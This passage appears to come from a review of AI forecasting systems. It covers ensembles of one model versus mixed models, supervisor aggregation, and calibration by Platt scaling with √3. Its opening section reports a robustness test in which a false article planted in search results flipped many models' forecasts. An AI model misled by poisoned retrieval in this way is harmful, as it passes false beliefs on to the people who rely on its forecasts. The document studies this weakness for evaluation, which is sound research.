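Zhang and Stadie placed the false article directly in the search results for 100 stock questions to measure its influence on systems that had read it. They counted how many forecasts that had opposed the article switched to agreeing with it. The rebuild reversed 54% of them, and simple forecasters using the same models reversed 80%. Even without a false article, 17% of forecasts changed sides when a simple forecaster ran twice.

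Averaging provided little of this protection. The article changed the decision in 60% of cases for the simple forecaster, 39% for a single agent in the rebuild and 34% for the rebuild's final forecast. The small gain from averaging fits the variance identity, because averaging cannot remove an error that most agents take from the same source. Most of the improvement therefore came from wider reading, since each agent read about 22 passages, including the article, and the simple forecaster read only five. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. With Grok 4.20 in every role, the rebuild reversed 96% of the forecasts that had opposed the article, about the same as a single call to Grok.

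When the systems did their own searching, the rebuild's wider search and its greater resistance had opposite effects. On stock questions, each system reversed 33% of opposing forecasts. The rebuild did worse on political questions, where it reversed 63% and the other system reversed 31%. On economic questions, the rebuild reversed 46% and the other system 30%.

The supervisor rarely changed the result. With the false article placed in the search results, the supervisor's written reasoning mentioned weak sourcing in 29% of runs, for example that the event appeared in only one report, but the supervisor replaced the mean in 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor replaced the mean in 15 of 180 runs. Of those changes, 11 moved the forecast towards the false article, and in all 11 the supervisor's own searches had returned the article.

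Zhang and Stadie conclude that the supervisor detects the problem but cannot act on it. That is slightly too strong, because the supervisor can replace the mean when its confidence is high. But doubting one source seldom justifies high confidence in a different forecast. Zhang and Stadie don't report in which direction the discarded proposals would have moved the forecasts, so it is unclear whether the confidence rule blocked good corrections or prevented more bad ones.

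Zhang and Stadie also give no override rate for runs without false news. The rates of 3% and 8% may not reflect normal use, since agents who have all read the same striking article may disagree less. They also didn't compare Brier scores for the supervisor and the plain mean, so the rebuild can't confirm or refute the original gain of 0.0015.

### Copies of one model or different models

The AIA Forecaster averages ten runs of the same model, o3, so averaging does not remove weaknesses that all the runs share. Several recent studies suggest that mixing models would help more. Different models disagree more than runs of one model do, and by the identity this lowers the error of their mean, as long as the added models are not much less accurate.

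Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, tested this on 113 Metaculus questions with five models. They scored every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but excluding it lowered the best combination's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because those two made similar forecasts and either could replace the other.

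Aitchison and colleagues allowed at most three forecasts from any model, so they never tested five runs of the best one. They also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates its score, and they reported no confidence intervals.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used far more data, covering 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench in 16 comparison groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In each group, they looked for two weaker forecasters whose weighted average could match the strongest single one. They found such a pair in 11 groups and came within 5% of the best Brier score in all 16. They learned the weights from separate questions, which guards against one form of overfitting. But each group had about 70 pairs on average and seems to count as a success if any pair succeeds, so some of the matches may be due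 to luck. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

The benefit of discussion between models also seems to depend on the models being different. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes an experiment with groups of three, which were either copies of one model or a mix of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model made a forecast, read the forecasts and reasoning of the whole group, and then revised its own. The group's answer was the median. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, deliberation improves accuracy in mixed groups but not among copies of the same model. The survey also describes evidence that models revise their forecasts more substantially when each has read different material.

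These findings fit the poor result of the reasoning supervisor, which could use only the arguments of ten o3 runs. They are less informative about the searching supervisor, because the model that combined the forecasts could not look up new facts in any of these experiments.

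## Evidence on calibration: the algebra, the original test and a 2026 retest

After the AIA Forecaster combines its forecasts into a single probability, it multiplies that probability's log odds by √3 on every question. This helps only if the model's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. On FB-7-21, the correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about four times the supervisor's apparent gain. When Bridgewater researchers repeated the correction in 2026 with a newer model and newer questions, it made the score slightly worse.

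### What hedging looks like

Alur and colleagues illustrate hedging with two excerpts from o3's reasoning. The first question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would gain value between 21 July and 20 August 2024. o3 estimated that the index rises in about 61% of such periods. It started from 0.62, considered the risk of disappointing news from the Federal Reserve, and answered 0.60. The index rose. The second question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record on 20 August. o3 noted that the record had stood for 14 years, which implied a chance of more than 99% of surviving any given week, but it lowered its forecast from 0.98 to 0.97 "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". Cielo kept the record.

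The swimming forecast is openly hedged, but the last cut raised its Brier score only from 0.0004 to 0.0009. The bond forecast may not be hedged at all. If such an index rises 61% of the time, 0.60 is a sensible forecast, and one rise does not show otherwise. Detecting hedging takes many forecasts. For example, if many events are forecast at 0.60 and 75% of them happen, the forecasts are too cautious.

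Alur and colleagues suspect that hedging comes from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They did not test this, but they found that simple changes to the prompt hardly reduced the hedging.

Other evidence suggests that models may often hedge only mildly. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,367 events from live prediction markets. Many of the models had small calibration errors, meaning that events happened about as often as those models forecast. However, the models saw market prices, which may have helped.

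### When scaling helps

Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log odds by a coefficient a, is equivalent to changing the forecast p to

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Suppose an event's true probability is q. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so only the distance between p and q matters. Scaling therefore improves the expected score only if q is closer to p′ than to p.

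| Forecast | After scaling by √3 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

Alur and colleagues warn that calibration helps only when the original forecast is on the correct side of 0.5. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because calibration can also move a forecast too far. If events forecast at 0.70 happen 74% of the time, the forecasts are too close to 0.5, but moving them to 0.81 makes the expected score worse. Likewise, if the true probability in the bond example was 0.61 or 0.62, moving the forecast from 0.60 to 0.67 overshot it, even though the score improved because the index happened to rise.

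A coefficient of √3 is too small to correct severe hedging. When the evidence warrants 0.85 and the model's forecast is 0.60, the correction raises it only to 0.67, and reaching 0.85 would take a coefficient of about 4.3. If a forecaster is already perfectly calibrated, the correction worsens its expected Brier score by (p′ − p)², which peaks at about 0.0145 for forecasts near 0.25 and 0.75.

### Scaling one number or ten

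Alur and colleagues also tried log-odds extremization, which averages the log odds of all n forecasts and multiplies the result by a. They show that this is Platt scaling applied to a different kind of average.

Let G be the geometric mean of the forecasts, which is the nth root of their product, and let H be the geometric mean of the values 1 − pᵢ. Because an average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean,

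(1/n) Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = ln(G/H)

G and H usually add up to less than 1, so dividing each by their sum gives two probabilities that add up to 1, g = G/(G + H) and 1 − g = H/(G + H). The ratio g/(1 − g) equals G/H, so multiplying the average log odds by a gives a · ln(g/(1 − g)), which is Platt scaling of g.

The two methods differ only in which average they scale, and the two averages are often nearly the same. In the airline example, both are 0.44. The averages diverge when some forecasts are close to 0 or 1. For two forecasts of 0.50 and 0.99, the ordinary mean is about 0.75 and the normalised geometric mean is 0.91.

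The system applies Platt scaling to a single number because log-odds extremization needs all ten forecasts. Extremization would therefore not work with a supervisor that replaces their average with its own forecast.

One of the paper's examples does not fit the system's formula. Alur and colleagues describe a forecast that moves from 0.497 to 0.381 and improves its Brier score by 0.102. Scaling the log odds by √3 would move 0.497 only to 0.495, and reaching 0.381 would take a coefficient of about 40. They note in a footnote that the correction changes almost nothing near 0.5. The example could come from log-odds extremization if a few of the ten forecasts were close to zero, because those would lower the average log odds much more than they would lower the ordinary mean.

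### Whether √3 suits ten runs of one model

The value √3 comes from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining the forecasts of several experts. A crowd's average forecast can need extremization because its members know different things. Suppose two people start at 0.50, and each sees a separate piece of evidence that justifies 0.70. If the pieces are independent, their log odds add up to a forecast of 0.84, so the average of 0.70 is too cautious. If both people have read the same article, 0.70 is correct and extremization makes the forecast worse.

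Ten runs of o3 fall somewhere between these cases, because they make different searches but share the same training and often find the same pages. Alur and colleagues do not show that a value proposed for experts also applies to copies of one model, or to a single forecast from a supervisor.

Random errors can also make an average too cautious. When the right answer is 95%, a forecast can be far too low but only slightly too high, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. Alur and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues for the point that the median can avoid this bias. The effect seems small for o3, since the median of its ten runs scored almost the same as their mean. The strongest argument for √3 is that the team did not choose it to fit the test questions.

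### The original test

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on FB-7-21. They gave some a fixed coefficient and fitted others to FB-7-21 itself, leaving out each item in turn, and separately to an older question set from Halawi and colleagues. The fitted corrections included isotonic regression, which fits a curve of any shape that never falls, and least squares, which fits a straight line.

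Without any correction, the score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fitted on the older set | Fitted on FB-7-21 | Fixed at √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.1125 | 0.1119 | – |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1134 | 0.1097 | – |
| Log-odds extremization | – | – | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1104 | 0.1071 | 0.1076 |

All eight versions beat the uncorrected forecasts, so the evidence of hedging doesn't depend on the choice of √3. The gains were much smaller when the team fitted the correction on other questions, which is the more realistic test for a fitted method. The fits on FB-7-21 may look too good because the same question can appear with several resolution dates, so leaving out one item keeps its near-duplicates in the fitting data.

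The team gives no significance tests for these gains. If the 498 items were independent, the standard error of the 0.0064 gain from fixed Platt scaling would be roughly 0.003. But they come from only 200 questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. The largest improvements came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, where the formula moves probabilities furthest.

Scaling also improves superforecasters' forecasts. Their best coefficient on these questions is 1.72, almost exactly √3, while the AIA Forecaster's is 2.27. The system scaled by √3 still scores better than the superforecasters scaled by 1.72, even though Alur and colleagues chose 1.72 to suit the superforecasters. This comparison is fairer than the headline one, which is between scaled AI forecasts and unscaled human ones. Before scaling, the mean of ten runs (0.1140) and the supervisor's forecasts (0.1125)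 both scored worse than the superforecasters (0.1110).

The superforecasters' result also weakens the explanation based on training with human feedback, because their forecasts needed a similar correction without such training. Combining several people's forecasts could explain the need for correction, and so could the question set, which may have rewarded confident forecasts from any forecaster.

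### The missing comparison with the supervisor

Platt scaling in this test scores 0.1076, the same as the full system's headline score. Alur and colleagues write that they obtained the lowest score by scaling the arithmetic mean of the forecasts. If so, averaging ten runs and applying a fixed formula is enough to match the full system, and the published scores show no benefit from the supervisor after calibration.

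However, the paper is ambiguous about whether the 0.1076 includes the supervisor, because it also cites the same results as evidence that scaling works well together with the supervisor. If it does, part of the gain over 0.1140 came from the supervisor, and scaling improved the score only from 0.1125 to 0.1076. The supervisor could then also explain why Platt scaling beat log-odds extremization, which can't use it. It is also possible that the scaled mean and the scaled supervisor forecasts happen to have the same score to four decimal places.

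The gains from the supervisor and from scaling may overlap, because a supervisor that confidently moves a forecast from 0.65 to 0.80 has already made much of the change that scaling would make. To measure what the supervisor adds, the team would have to report scores for both the scaled mean and the scaled supervisor forecasts from the same ten runs.

### The retest with GPT-5.1

In 2026, Yuan and colleagues, a team from Bridgewater and MIT that includes Alur, tested the fixed √3 correction again as a baseline for a new method. They applied it to the GPT-5.1 forecasts from their averaging experiment, which covered 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions, counting each resolution date separately. They weighted market and dataset questions equally in the score.

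| Method | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.1 run | 0.1517 | – |
| One run, scaled by √3 | 0.1542 | +1.7% |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.6% |
| Trained supervisor | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Trained supervisor without the written reasoning | 0.1476 | −2.7% |

Yuan and colleagues report no p-value for scaled against unscaled forecasts. A rough calculation gives a standard error of about 0.0025, the same size as the loss in accuracy, so the result does not establish that scaling makes forecasts worse. But it is much harder to reconcile with the 5.6% improvement in the original test.

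Scaling also made related forecasts less consistent. If a model gives 0.60 to both an event and its opposite, the two forecasts add up to 1.20 before scaling and 1.34 after. Across the test set, the average squared error of such sums rose by 61%.

The trained supervisor works differently from the one in the AIA Forecaster. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes logically related questions, such as whether the opposite will happen or whether a broader event will occur that must occur if the original one does. GPT-5.1 forecasts them all. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the forecasts and reasoning together and revises each probability without searching. Yuan and colleagues trained it on past outcomes to be accurate and consistent while staying close to the original forecasts.

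The trained model's improvement over a single run is significant (p = 0.0012), but its lead over the mean of ten runs is not (p = 0.21). The related questions may also matter little for accuracy, since the score still improved by 8.9% when the team trained the model on ten runs of the same question instead. The reasoning matters much more. Without it, the model could still learn to correct the probabilities from the questions and numbers, but the score improved by only 2.7%. This suggests that, on these questions, a learned correction improves the forecasts little without the evidence behind them.

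### Why the results may differ

Alur and colleagues scaled an average of ten runs, whereas Yuan and colleagues scaled a single run. (Their appendix calls it an ensemble mean, but its unscaled score is that of a single run.) Near 50%, multiplying log odds by √3 also multiplies a run's random deviation by about 1.73, which triples its contribution to the squared error. Averaging the runs first removes most of that deviation. GPT-5.1's forecasts also varied more between runs than o3's. Yuan and colleagues had ten runs for every question, so they could have scaled the mean, but they don't report a score for a scaled mean.

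GPT-5.1 may also hedge less than o3 or make a different kind of error. Yuan and colleagues improved the score by 1.2% by lowering every forecast by the same proportion, which suggests that the model's probabilities may be too high overall. Multiplying log odds by √3 cannot correct that, because it raises forecasts above 50% and lowers those below 50% symmetrically. The general form of Platt scaling also adds a constant, which can correct the error by moving all forecasts in one direction.

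The prompt is a less likely explanation. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. If anything, that warning should encourage hedging and make scaling more useful. The original agents' prompts are unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare them with this one.

The questions also changed. Market questions made up about 15% of FB-7-21 but half of the score in the retest. The original agents saw market prices, while Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction market sites. They do not report the effect of scaling separately for market and other questions, and neither team varied the model, the averaging and the questions one at a time.

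### Corrections fitted to data

Metaculus found a clearer benefit when it fitted Platt scaling to the forecasts of bots in two quarterly tournaments. According to its review of 11 analyses, recalibration improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes/no questions (p = 0.0005), more than twice the original gain from √3. But a fitted correction can move forecasts towards 50% or away from it, and the review does not report which happened. The result supports correcting a forecaster's measured errors, which is different from extremizing every forecast by a fixed amount.

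The right correction may also vary by type of question. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, an earlier version of the paper on agents that keep running summaries, Murphy (2026) fitted one coefficient for all questions and a separate constant for each source. Forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on temperature questions from the DBnomics database. A single coefficient above 1 would improve the temperature forecasts but worsen the Polymarket ones.

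In that version, the system's score rose from 81.0 to 83.1 with one correction for all sources and to 83.5 with the separate constants. These gains are weak evidence of better calibration because the score was based on the average absolute error, |p − outcome|. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has one of 0.30. The measure therefore rewards extreme forecasts even when they are badly calibrated.

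Murphy's revised version bases the score on squared errors. It finds no clear overall gain from calibration with Gemini 3.1 Pro and only small, preliminary gains with Kimi K2.5. Murphy also warns that the fitted results may be optimistic, because the data used to correct a question's forecast could include the same question with other resolution dates.

Some successful bot builders limit extreme forecasts instead. Among the prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, those who set a minimum and maximum for their probabilities tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48), though this may partly reflect more careful design. The risk of extremizing also depends on the scoring rule. Scaling the log odds by √3 moves a forecast of 0.98 to about 0.999. If the event then doesn't happen, the Brier score rises only from 0.96 to nearly 1, but the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit,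 becomes about 1.7 times as large as it was at 0.98.
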